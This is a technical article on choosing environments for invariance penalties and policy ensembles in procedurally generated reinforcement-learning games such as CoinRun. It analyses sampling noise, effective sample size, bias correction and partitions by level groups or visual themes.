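| Frames per round | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Average frames per level | 82 | 131 |
| Frames per minibatch | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Average frames per level in a minibatch | 10 | 16 |

In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, CoinRun episodes averaged 45 to 50 frames, so an average of 82 frames per level is less than two episodes. The frames are also spread unevenly across levels. A round contains roughly 345 episodes, and if each starts on a randomly chosen level, about 35 of the 200 levels don't appear at all and another 60 or so appear only once.

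A level gets far more frames over a whole run than in a single round, but the policy changes after every round. This also changes the loss the penalty is supposed to measure, so old frames are an imperfect substitute for new ones.

### Correlated frames

The 82 frames are also far from independent. The character moves only a little between one frame and the next, so a model that misjudges one frame will probably misjudge its neighbour. This is autocorrelation. Suppose the losses on neighbouring frames have correlation $\rho$, and the correlation falls to $\rho^k$ for frames $k$ steps apart. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on a single frame, the variance of the average over $n$ frames is approximately

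$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For independent frames it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $n = 82$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $82 \times 0.1/1.9 \approx 4.3$, so the 82 frames are worth about four independent ones. The formula is an approximation for long sequences, and the exact figure for one unbroken run of 82 frames is 4.9. At $\rho = 0.95$ the approximation gives 2.1. The value 0.9 is illustrative. It means the correlation halves about every seven frames, which seems plausible for a game in which an obstacle stays in view for some time, but an experimenter would have to measure the correlation in the agent's own losses.

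Experiments on Atari games suggest that 82 frames would be too few even without this correlation. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) measured the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient. For seven Atari games, its average over training ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 frames. At 82 frames, the squared noise would be between 12 and 240 times the squared gradient. These figures describe the gradient with respect to all of a network's weights, so they don't apply directly to IRMv1's single multiplier. They are more relevant to V-REx, whose update multiplies each level's gradient by how far that level's loss is from the average.

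### Features that never change within a level

More episodes reduce the error in a level's average loss, but they can't help with a feature that is the same throughout the level, such as its theme. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people in each household, and their formula for cluster sampling applies here. With $n$ frames in total, $b$ frames from each level, and a correlation $r$ between two frames of the same level,

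$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\,r}$$

A round of 16,384 frames from 200 levels, with $b \approx 82$, gives these effective sample sizes:

| Correlation within a level, $r$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,384 |
| 0.1 | 1,802 |
| 0.5 | 395 |
| 1 | 200 |

For a feature that is constant within a level, such as its theme, $r = 1$ and the denominator is $b$. The effective sample size is then $n/b$, the number of levels, and it would stay at 200 even with ten times as many frames per level. If each level is its own environment, every environment has only one effective sample of the feature, which isn't enough to tell whether a theme and a good action usually go together.

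### Why noise inflates both penalties

Errors in the estimated losses don't cancel out, because both penalties square them. For IRMv1, let $g$ be the true derivative of a level's loss with respect to the multiplier $w$, and $\hat g$ its estimate from $n$ independent samples, each with variance $s^2$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

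McCandlish and colleagues give the same formula for a whole gradient vector and note that the $1/n$ factor is exact only for independent samples. When frames are correlated, $n$ has to be the effective sample size.

For V-REx, write each estimated loss as $\hat R_e = R_e + \varepsilon_e$, where the errors $\varepsilon_e$ are independent, average zero and have variance $v_e/n_e$. The variance of the estimated losses across $m$ environments then has the expected value

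$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_m)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^m \frac{v_e}{n_e}$$

The last term is the average sampling variance, apart from a factor of $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.995 for 200 levels.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of frames and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The loss has variance $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so with four effective samples per level, the sampling variance of each level's mean loss is 0.04. If differences between themes add a true variance of 0.01, as in the 200-level example, the measured penalty is about 0.05, and four fifths of it is sampling noise.

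The amount that noise adds to the penalty depends on the model's errors, so noise can change how models rank. Suppose the errors of the flower and the causal cue from that example now occur from moment to moment within each level, at the same overall rates in each theme. The flower's true V-REx penalty is 0.01 and the causal cue's is 0. With four effective samples per level, noise adds 0.029 to the flower's penalty and 0.047 to the causal cue's. The estimates are then 0.039 and 0.047, which makes the causal cue look less stable than the flower. The order becomes correct only with more than seven effective samples per level, which requires more than 133 frames at $\rho = 0.9$. The hard setting has 131 frames per level, which is slightly too few.

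In IRMv1, noise in the penalty estimate pushes the model towards uninformative predictions. In the squared-error version of the example, the predictor is $a$ times the causal cue, and the best predictor has $a = 0.5$ and a true penalty of zero. The variance of the derivative is $3a^2$, so with four effective samples, noise adds $0.75a^2$ to the estimated penalty. Shrinking $a$ reduces this term. At $\lambda = 10$, the noise term moves the minimum of the objective from $a = 0.5$ to about $a = 0.03$, where the model barely uses a good cue.

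### Removing the bias

Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias from IRMv1 by using two separate batches from each environment. If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are independent estimates of the same derivative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1\,\hat g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2] = g^2$$

The paper's sample code shuffles each environment's data, computes one derivative from the even-numbered examples and another from the odd-numbered ones, and multiplies the two. Both derivatives are noisy estimates, but the examples there are independent draws, so the errors are unrelated and their product averages zero.

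The product of the two estimates is biased when both use frames from a single episode. Its expected value is then $g^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g_1, \hat g_2)$, and shuffling puts neighbouring frames into different halves, so the two estimates share most of their error. For one unbroken run of 82 frames with $\rho = 0.9$, about 95% of the original bias remains. The two batches must therefore come from separate episodes. Two episodes of the same level under the same policy have independent errors because the agent samples its actions separately in each.

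In the standard easy setting, only about half the levels would have two episodes in a given round. A better schedule could largely solve this, since two CoinRun episodes in each of 200 levels take about 19,000 frames, not many more than the usual 16,384. The product is noisy and can be negative in a single level, so only the average over levels matters. If the true derivative is zero and each episode supplies two effective samples, the standard deviation of the average over 200 levels is about $0.035s^2$. Squaring a single estimate from all four samples would give a bias of $0.25s^2$.

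The same idea works for V-REx if we compute every level's loss twice, from separate episodes, and replace the variance across levels with the covariance between the two sets of losses. The errors in the two sets are independent, so the expected covariance is the true variance of the losses. McCandlish and colleagues correct the squared gradient differently, by comparing its size in a small and a large batch. If the small batch is one episode and the large batch is two, averaging the small-batch term over both episodes reduces their formula to the product $\hat g_1\hat g_2$.

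When an environment contains several levels and the aim is to learn about the generator as a whole, each level should go into only one batch. Two batches that contain the same levels share whatever is peculiar to those levels, even if their episodes are separate.

Even an unbiased penalty on single levels measures the wrong thing in most games. It estimates the true variation between levels, much of which comes from difficulty, and that variation is zero for an agent that has memorised every level. Treating each level as its own environment is more promising when a level contains many separate decisions and a cue's reliability differs between levels. A long maze with 50 forks, each with its own flower, could supply up to 50 samples of the flower's reliability, compared with one from a level with a single fork.

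## Groups of levels as environments

Pooling several levels into each environment is the obvious way to give each environment more data. If 200 levels are split into four groups of 50, each group gets about 4,096 of the 16,384 frames in an easy-mode round. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, these carry as much information as about 216 independent frames, compared with four for a single level. When the causal cue's errors varied from moment to moment, noise added 0.047 to its V-REx penalty with single levels, but it adds about 0.0007 with four groups. Each group also contains 50 independent samples of anything that stays fixed within a level, such as its theme.

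The drawback of grouping levels is that averaging hides the differences within each group, so the choice of groups determines which differences a penalty can detect. Random groups differ only by chance, while groups chosen by a measured property, such as difficulty or layout size, differ in that property and anything correlated with it.

### Random groups and ranges of seeds

When levels are grouped at random, every group has the same distribution, so both true penalties are zero for a trained predictor that has learned nothing specific to these levels. Every representation then passes the invariance test of Arjovsky and colleagues, even one that encodes only the flower from the 200-level example. Invariant risk minimization therefore reduces to ordinary training.

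Ranges of consecutive seeds are random groups too, because the seed number is arbitrary. An experiment in *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) may seem to contradict this. Agents learned from 1,000 recorded steps of play on the target levels, 100 to 199, and 40,000 on one of three source ranges (0 to 99, 25 to 124, or 50 to 149). The paper describes the difference between source and target as a "dynamics gap" that shrinks as the ranges share more levels. Average scores rose with the overlap in all five games tested. In Miner, one of the two algorithms scored 3.58 with no shared levels, 5.31 with 25 and 7.24 with 50.

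The gap matters to an agent that learns from 100 levels, but it comes from which levels happened to be drawn. The third range probably did best because it contained half of the target levels. With 100,000 seeds in each range, the gap would nearly disappear.

The measured penalty in random groups isn't exactly zero, because the groups differ by chance. Let $S$ be the variance of the losses of $N$ individual levels. If chance divides these levels into $m$ equal groups, the expected V-REx penalty is

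$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)\big] = S\,\frac{m-1}{N-1}$$

With $m = N$ this is the penalty for single levels, so random groups penalise the same quantity more weakly, and the penalty has the same faults. For four groups of 50 the factor is 3/199, and multiplying $\beta$ by about 66 would restore the full strength.

### Cues memorised from a few levels

Chance differences between groups can still be useful, but only if a separate model learns from each group. Suppose an arrangement of crates appears in 4 of the 200 levels, and jumping happens to be right in all four. A single model trained on all 200 levels can learn to jump whenever it sees that arrangement, and this rule causes no errors in any group.

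If the levels are divided randomly into four groups of 50, the probability that at least one group contains none of the four levels with crates is about 90%. A model trained only on that group has no reason to jump at the crates, and its disagreement with models trained on the other groups suggests that the rule is based on few levels. A cue that appears in 40 levels will almost certainly appear in every group.

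This separates well-supported rules from poorly supported ones, which isn't the same as separating causes from spurious features. All four models would learn to follow the flower, since doing so is correct in about 85% of the levels in each group.

Two methods use such disagreements. Each trains an ensemble of policies and links them together, without adding an IRM or V-REx penalty.

### Ten subsets and a consensus policy

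Bertran and colleagues divided 500 CoinRun levels into ten subsets, which would be 50 levels each if they were equal. All subsets share the part of the network that turns the agent's observations into an internal representation $b$. On top of it, each subset has its own policy layer and value layer, which learn only from that subset's levels. The consensus policy is the average of the $M = 10$ subset policies:

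$$\bar\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m(a \mid b)$$

The consensus policy collects all the training data and also plays the new levels. Collecting data this way helps when one subset's policy has learned a shortcut, such as always making a blind jump that is safe in a certain level. If the other nine policies jump there with probability 0.1, the consensus policy jumps with probability 0.19, so the agent seldom gets the experience that would reinforce the shortcut. Because the data don't come from the policy that is learning, the method reweights them by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the actions taken, and limits extreme weights.

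| Training method | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| Weight decay and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Consensus of ten subsets | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

Weight decay discourages large network weights, and Cutout covers random rectangles of the image. The ensemble used weight decay but not Cutout, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. Compared with that row, the ensemble closed nearly half the gap to training on unlimited levels. Its lead over Cutout is 0.24, about the size of the reported uncertainty in each figure.

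Bertran and colleagues also ran a control in which each subset's own policy gathered the data for that subset. This control did worse on new levels and stayed further from the policy learned on unlimited levels. Its subset policies also grew less similar to each other. When the consensus policy gathered the data, the cosine similarity between the subset policies' weights clustered around 0.92 (1 means the weights point in the same direction), but the control showed no such clustering. Much of the benefit therefore depends on collecting the data jointly, not just on dividing the levels.

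The experiment doesn't establish that the subsets matter, because it didn't test ten policies that each learned from all 500 levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained several new networks to imitate a fully trained agent, all on the same data. When the data were diverse, the average of these networks could generalise significantly better than the original agent, even though the levels weren't grouped. So some of the gain in CoinRun may come from averaging alone.

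### Linked policies on overlapping samples

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) observe in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a few hundred training levels don't determine what the rest of the game is like. On a new level, the agent is in effect playing one of several possible games without knowing which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a decision process in which the identity of the game is hidden.

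One example is an agent that has to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it is right. An ordinary agent learns one fixed answer per picture, which is ideal on the training pictures. On a new picture, it may repeat the same wrong answer until it reaches the 20-step limit. An agent that tries its second choice after a wrong guess does better on new pictures, although it has no advantage in training.

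Their algorithm, LEEP, approximates the set of possible games with bootstrap samples: it draws levels at random from the 200, with replacement, once for each of four policies. If a sample consists of 200 draws, it contains about 127 distinct levels, so the samples overlap. Each policy $\pi_i$ learns by PPO on its own sample, with an added penalty for departing from a combined policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a|s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j \pi_j(a'|s)}$$

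The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. One member that differs from the rest is therefore enough to make the agent try both directions. If three members go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go right only 30% of the time.

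Ghosh and colleagues prove that a related objective gives the best policy for the sampled games if $\alpha$ is large enough. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and four policies, the theorem requires an $\alpha$ of about 3,500. They used 1 after trying four values on Maze, so the evidence for LEEP comes from experiments.

In those experiments, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and tied with it on BigFish with less variation between runs. In a harder test with only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the divergence penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the test return. Distral, a similarly structured method for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning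 on the training levels but didn't generalise as well.

A later comparison is much less favourable to LEEP. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 Procgen games with 200 levels and 25 million steps. It scored above PPO on new levels in only three games: Maze (6.6 against 5.6), Heist (4.5 against 2.4) and BigFish (4.9 against 2.9). In StarPilot it scored 3.2 on new levels against PPO's 24.9, but its training score was also low, at 5.3 against 29.0, so it had barely learned the game. One likely reason is that LEEP divides its training frames among four policies, while PPO uses them all to train one.

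Zisselman and colleagues' own method, ExpGen, trains ten policies with no penalty for disagreement. When too few of them agree on an action, a separate policy trained to explore takes over for a while. With PPO, ExpGen scored higher than LEEP in 15 of the 16 games, including Maze, where it scored 8.3. Disagreement between policies is evidently useful in these games, and the agent can use it without a divergence penalty.

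### Groups that match and groups that differ

Ghosh and colleagues require each group to be a sample of the whole distribution of levels, because each policy is supposed to represent good play in one possible version of the whole game. A policy trained on a single level learns a route through that level. Four such policies would disagree because their levels differ, so their disagreement would be weak evidence about whether the right action on a new level is uncertain.

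The same objection applies to one of several disjoint groups, such as all the large mazes. Methods for learning several tasks use groups like these because specialised policies make the training tasks easier to solve. LEEP, by contrast, is meant to stop policies from fitting individual levels. Bertran and colleagues similarly assume that each subset is large enough to be representative. Disjoint groups can meet that condition, provided levels are assigned to them at random.

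An invariance penalty needs groups that differ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when the makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shuffled the images, they discarded the information about which features are stable across writers. Grouping levels at random likewise discards the information about which features are stable across themes.

Which kind of group is better depends on the levels the agent will face. In the 200-level example, the flower is right in 85% of levels and the causal cue in 75%. If new levels come from the same generator with the same mix of themes, the flower is still the better cue, and a penalty that makes the agent ignore it lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. The penalty helps only if the agent will face enough levels where the flower is less reliable than the causal cue, for example because they have a new theme.

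In Procgen's standard test, the main danger is that the agent learns a rule from too few levels, so the approach of Ghosh and colleagues suits that test better than an invariance penalty does. There would be more reason to use an invariance penalty if the test used unseen themes.

An agent can memorise levels even when they look identical. Zisselman and colleagues describe a maze whose walls and goal are invisible, so all mazes look the same. An agent with memory can still feel its way along the walls, work out which training maze it is in, and follow the route it learned there. They trained such an agent on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. Making the agent ignore a level's appearance would not have helped, because the mazes already looked the same.

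### How many levels to put in a group

With a fixed number of levels, larger groups reduce noise but leave fewer groups to compare. The table shows this trade-off for 200 levels in easy mode. The fourth column gives the expected V-REx penalty on the causal cue due to chance alone, where the cue is wrong in a quarter of the levels. The last column applies the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues and assumes that the groups truly differ and are in general position.

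| Groups | Levels per group | Frames per group per round | Chance penalty on the causal cue | Spurious dimensions that IRM could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 82 | 0.1875 | 199 |
| 20 | 10 | 819 | 0.0179 | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,638 | 0.0085 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.0028 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8,192 | 0.0009 | 1 |

The partition by theme gave the flower a penalty of 0.01. With ten groups, chance differences alone give the causal cue a penalty almost as large. Groups chosen by a property also have chance differences of roughly this size, in addition to the real differences.

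Adding groups therefore helps only if they bring a new contrast. Splitting each theme into two random halves turns two environments into four, but the true variance of the flower's losses stays at 0.01, while the part due to chance triples from about 0.0006 to 0.0018. For a penalty on 200 levels, groups of 50 to 100 levels seem a reasonable start, which allows one to three independent contrasts.

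Ensembles involve a different trade-off, between leaving a rule out of some groups and giving each policy more levels to learn from. With four disjoint groups of 50, the crate rule from four levels had a 90% chance of being absent from at least one group. With four bootstrap samples of 200 draws each, that chance is only about 7%, but each policy learns from about 127 distinct levels instead of 50 and should play better. Neither Bertran and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues compared different numbers of groups. Ghosh and colleagues report that limited GPU memory made more than four policies impractical, so four isn't necessarily the best number.

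### Groups by difficulty

To get groups that differ, an experimenter might sort the levels by difficulty, for instance by a trained agent's average return. The groups will then have very different losses, but much of the difference may be unrelated to spurious features.

In the 200-level game, suppose that half the levels are hard because they contain more off-screen dangers. The causal cue is right in 90% of the easy levels and 60% of the hard ones, which still averages 75%. The flower is right in 85% of both. The V-REx variance is 0.0225 for the causal cue and 0 for the flower, so only the causal cue is penalized. Since the flower also has the lower average error, no value of $\beta$ gives the causal cue a lower V-REx objective.

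The penalty can do harm even in a game without flowers. A model that follows the causal cue has losses of 0.10 on easy levels and 0.40 on hard ones, and it can bring them closer together by making more mistakes on the easy levels. If it adds $d$ to its loss there, the V-REx objective is

$$0.5 + d + \beta\,\frac{(0.3-d)^2}{4}$$

At $\beta = 20$, the value above which the partition by theme favoured the causal cue, the minimum is at $d = 0.2$. The model's error rate rises from 10% to 30% on easy levels and does not improve on hard ones.

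*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that IRM handles environments that differ in noise better than V-REx does. This should help when the model predicts returns and hard levels only make the returns vary more around the same average. It doesn't help when difficulty makes the cue less reliable. With the earlier coding of +1 and −1, the average product of the causal cue and the correct path is 0.8 in easy levels and 0.2 in hard ones, so no single positive weight on the cue removes the IRMv1 penalty in both. A model that can detect how hard a level is could avoid that penalty by relying more on the cue in easy levels, but its error rates would still differ between easy and hard levels, and V-REx would still penalise that difference.

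One possible correction is to subtract a baseline from each group's loss, equal to the loss a good predictor would have on that group. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss such baselines for a method that minimises the worst loss, where the baselines can keep noisy environments from dominating. For game levels, however, nobody knows the right baseline in advance. An agent trained on unlimited levels could supply it, but an experimenter with such an agent would have little need for the penalty.

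Balancing difficulty across groups is simpler. The experimenter can rank the levels by difficulty, give each group the same share of easy and hard ones, and let the groups differ in a property that might expose a spurious feature, such as layout size. In *Sonic*, the same timer reading would correspond to different places in short and long levels, so grouping by length could expose an agent's reliance on the timer. But longer levels are often harder, so balancing requires short and long levels of similar difficulty, and there may be few of those among 200.

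## Visual themes and other known generator factors as environments

A level generator sets each level's theme, layout and enemies before the first frame appears. An experimenter who can read these settings, or generator factors, can build environments that differ in a known way, for example by putting all the levels with one theme together. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the factors that the generator sets.
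2. Choose those that should not change the right action.
3. Record their values for every training level.
4. Put levels with the same or similar values into the same environment.
5. Balance the environments in difficulty and in number of levels.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because the penalty discourages any relationship that varies with the chosen factor, including relationships that aren't spurious.

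### The procedure in CoinRun

The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* is a modified version of Procgen that can withhold part of a factor's range during training. For CoinRun it covers background images, player sprites, enemy sprites and the difficulty of the platforms. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, went further and exposed more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, including the character's speed and jumping ability. A first sorting for CoinRun might look like this:

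| Factor | Effect on the right action | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Background image | None | Partition |
| Player sprite | None, if all sprites collide with things in the same way | Partition |
| Enemy sprite | None, if all enemies move and kill in the same way | Partition, after checking |
| Number or difficulty of platform sections | Same rules, but more mistakes | Balance across environments |
| Speed or jumping ability | Can change it | Hold constant |

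Recording the theme takes some work because standard Procgen doesn't report it. Three switches affect how levels look. Setting `use_backgrounds` to false makes backgrounds plain black, setting `restrict_themes` to true limits a game to one theme, and setting `use_monochrome_assets` to true replaces the artwork with single-coloured rectangles. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many games in parallel, backgrounds are on by default and the other two switches are off. These switches apply to every level, so an experimenter can't use them to find out which background a particular level has.

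One way to identify each level's background is to compile Procgen from source and add a line that exports the background's number with each frame. C-Procgen's `get_context()` function returns the current episode's parameters and takes about a fifth as long as one step of the game. Tan and colleagues list parameters for the game's mechanics, rewards, character, map and special features, so the background may still need its own export. With only 200 levels, it's also practical to save the first frame of each and sort the images by hand.

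A game may have too many backgrounds for each to be an environment. If there were 40, each would appear in about five of the 200 levels. The experimenter would then have to group the backgrounds into two to four sets, preferably by a property that could mislead the agent, such as brightness. Grouping them at random would average out most of the differences between the sets.

V-REx weights environments equally, so if one theme has 150 levels and another has 50, each level of the second theme counts three times as much. Tan and colleagues point out that settings with longer episodes contribute more samples, so themes can have unequal numbers of frames even when they have equal numbers of levels.

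A trained agent's success rate can be a misleading measure for balancing difficulty, because the agent may already rely on the spurious feature. In the 200-level example, an agent that follows the flower succeeds in 95% of A levels and 75% of B levels, so theme B looks harder. If the experimenter discarded easy-looking A levels until the success rates matched, following the flower would succeed in 75% of levels in both themes, and the penalty could no longer detect that the flower is spurious.

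It is safer to balance the factors that make a level hard, such as the number of platform sections. One can also measure difficulty with an agent trained and tested on plain black backgrounds, as long as changing the background leaves each seed's layout unchanged. Procgen's difficulty setting is too coarse for this purpose because some levels in easy mode are harder than some in hard mode, as Tan and colleagues show.

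### When a factor is admissible

Sonar and colleagues require the differences between environments to leave the optimal actions unaffected. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, by Amy Zhang, Clare Lyle and colleagues, has a stricter condition. A block MDP is a decision problem in which every observation identifies one hidden state. The environments share the hidden states, the rules and the rewards, and differ only in how they turn a state into an observation. The interventions that define the environments must therefore not act on the reward's causal ancestors, meaning its direct and indirect causes.

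The condition covers ancestors because an agent needs to predict its return as well as its next reward. In CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

A CoinRun background meets both conditions. Changing it affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to it, because saws still kill the agent and the coin still gives a reward.

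Layout size is a less clear case. It affects when the agent reaches the coin, so it fails the stricter condition, but it can still meet the condition of Sonar and colleagues if the best response to a given obstacle is the same in short and long levels. Its suitability then depends on what the model predicts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a coin worth 10 points has a discounted value of 6.1 from 50 steps away and 3.7 from 100. Two identical-looking frames from a short and a long level can therefore need the same action but have different values. Partitioning by length could work for a penalty on action errors, but a penalty on value errors would wrongly penalize this difference in value.

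### What the penalty does with an inadmissible factor

Jumping ability is an inadmissible factor. Suppose the character can jump four tiles in one environment and six in the other, and nothing on the screen shows which. In each environment, half the chasms are three tiles wide and half are five. The agent should jump if it can reach the other side and take a lower path if it can't.

The width rule, "jump only over narrow chasms", is always right for the weak jumper and right half the time for the strong one, so its losses are 0 and 0.5. A flower that marks the right choice 70% of the time in both environments has losses of 0.3 and 0.3. The width rule has the lower total loss, 0.5 against 0.6, but its losses have a variance of 0.0625 and the flower's have none, so the flower has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 1.6. The flower also has the lower objective under a strong IRMv1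 penalty, because no single positive weight on width is optimal in both environments.

The width of a chasm is a real cause of the right action, but the penalty discards it because the experimenter changed how width affects that action between environments. If the screen showed the character's jumping ability, a model could combine it with the width to choose the right action in both environments, and the penalty would do no harm.

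Krueger and colleagues give a more general version in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. In a simplified form, it extends the earlier example with $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ by letting three variances differ: $\sigma_1^2$ for the cause $X_1$, $\sigma_Y^2$ for the noise in the target $Y$, and $\sigma_2^2$ for the noise in the effect $X_2$. The predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ then has the squared-error loss

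$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2 + b^2\sigma_2^2$$

If one of the three variances differs between environments, the losses are equal only when its coefficient is zero. As the penalty weight grows, V-REx approaches the predictor that minimizes the rest of the loss with that coefficient at zero.

| What differs between environments | Condition for equal losses | Resulting predictor |
|---|---|---|
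| Noise in the effect, $\sigma_2^2$ | $b = 0$ | The cause alone |
| Noise in the target, $\sigma_Y^2$ | $b = 1$ | The effect alone |
| Spread of the cause, $\sigma_1^2$ | $a + b = 1$ | The same as in ordinary training |

The model and the penalty are the same in all three rows, so differences in what V-REx learns come only from the partition. A theme that changes how reliably a flower marks the path belongs in the first row. A factor that makes outcomes less predictable belongs in the second, and one that only changes how often wide chasms appear belongs in the third.

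In one of the simulations with varying target noise, the squared error of the V-REx model's weights on non-causal variables averaged 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the target's variance from each environment's loss. This reduced the error to 1.04 but made the results much worse in simulations with constant target noise.

IRM makes a weaker assumption, that the average target given its causes is the same in every environment. Differences in jumping ability violate even this assumption because they change that average.

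### How experiments have drawn the lines

Sonar and colleagues tested their method, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), on three partitions. IPO trains a separate policy for each environment instead of using IRMv1 or V-REx, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. IPO updates the policies in turn, changing each one to increase the average policy's return in that environment while holding the others fixed. Under mild assumptions, the points at which no policy can be improved by changing it alone correspond to invariant policies.

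In the key-and-door game introduced earlier, the two training environments differed in the colour of the key. On new levels with red or green keys, IPO and ordinary PPO both had an average return of 0.94. On grey keys, IPO's return was 0.85 ± 0.03 and PPO's was 0.80 ± 0.12 (mean ± standard deviation over ten training runs). The means differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that IPO's average return is higher. There is stronger evidence that IPO's returns vary less between runs, but IPO also used half of PPO's learning rate, which may have helped.

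The key colours show that an admissible factor isn't necessarily informative. PPO had the same return with red and green keys, so a V-REx penalty on returns would have been close to zero for agents that then did worse with grey keys. Grey was also an unusual test. The game encodes colours as whole numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the agent had to handle a number far outside its training range.

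The linear control task, a version of the two-part model by Song and colleagues, satisfies the detection condition much better. The agent controls a system described by 20 numbers. It sees a full description of this state, plus 1,000 distractors computed from the state by a formula that changes between environments. The table gives the average cost in a new environment (lower is better).

| Training environments | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
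|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the pooled cost | 97.7 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| The same with a wide two-layer policy | 86.2 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 64.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Policy given the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO did better with three environments than plain gradient descent did with ten. Going from two environments to ten cut IPO's excess cost over the policy with the true state by about three quarters. This is good evidence that more environments help when each brings a real difference. However, with five environments and only 100 distractors, the two-layer policy, which did not use the partition, had a lower cost (36.3) than IPO (42.5).

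The third experiment divided simulated doors by hinge friction. Of the 32 training doors, three quarters had no friction and one quarter had friction of 0.1, while the other properties varied at random. At a test friction of 1.1, IPO opened 99.0% of doors and PPO opened 96.6%. At 1.5, IPO opened 81.0% and PPO 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs, so the success rates alone don't show which method is better.

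IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while in three of five PPO pushed with the outside of the hook, a technique that works less reliably on stiff doors. Friction changes how the door moves, so it fails the stricter condition from the block-MDP paper. It meets the condition of Sonar and colleagues only approximately, since a stiffer door needs more force even if the best technique is the same.

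In the control tasks described earlier, Krueger and colleagues included a copy of part of the state, multiplied by 1 and 2 in training and by 3 in the test. They added noise to the original but not to the copy, so the copy was the better predictor during training. The multiplier does not affect the state, the reward or the best action, so it is admissible under both conditions.

To see why the copy is harmful, suppose a model estimates the true value as $b$ times the copy. The best $b$ for the two training environments together is 0.6, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 1.2 times the true value. In the test environment, the same $b$ gives an estimate of 1.8 times the true value, so the error is twice the largest training error. No nonzero $b$ is right in both training environments, so an invariance penalty can detect the copy.

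Krueger and colleagues applied the penalty to a network that predicted the next three rewards from the observation and the next three actions. They chose the penalty weight on one task, swinging up a pole, and kept it for making a robot walk and spinning an object with a finger, the two tasks on which V-REx beat IRM and ordinary training. This makes it less likely that V-REx did better only because they tuned it to those two tasks.

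Zhang and colleagues used the same multipliers on the pole task. Their method for images and other complex observations, MISA, learns one representation that predicts rewards and next states in all environments and another that captures what is specific to each environment. It trains a classifier to identify the environment from the shared representation, and trains that representation to make the classifier fail. MISA had a much smaller generalization gap than training on the pooled data or applying IRM to the value loss.

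They also tested partitions that resemble visual themes. In one experiment, a simulated running robot appeared against a different background colour in each of two training environments, and the test used new colours. MISA predicted the robot's movements against the new colours with less error than a model trained on the pooled data. IRM started with a much larger error that fell slowly, and it was hard to tune. In another experiment, the two training environments had different camera angles. On a third angle, MISA's errors in imitating an expert grew during training, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

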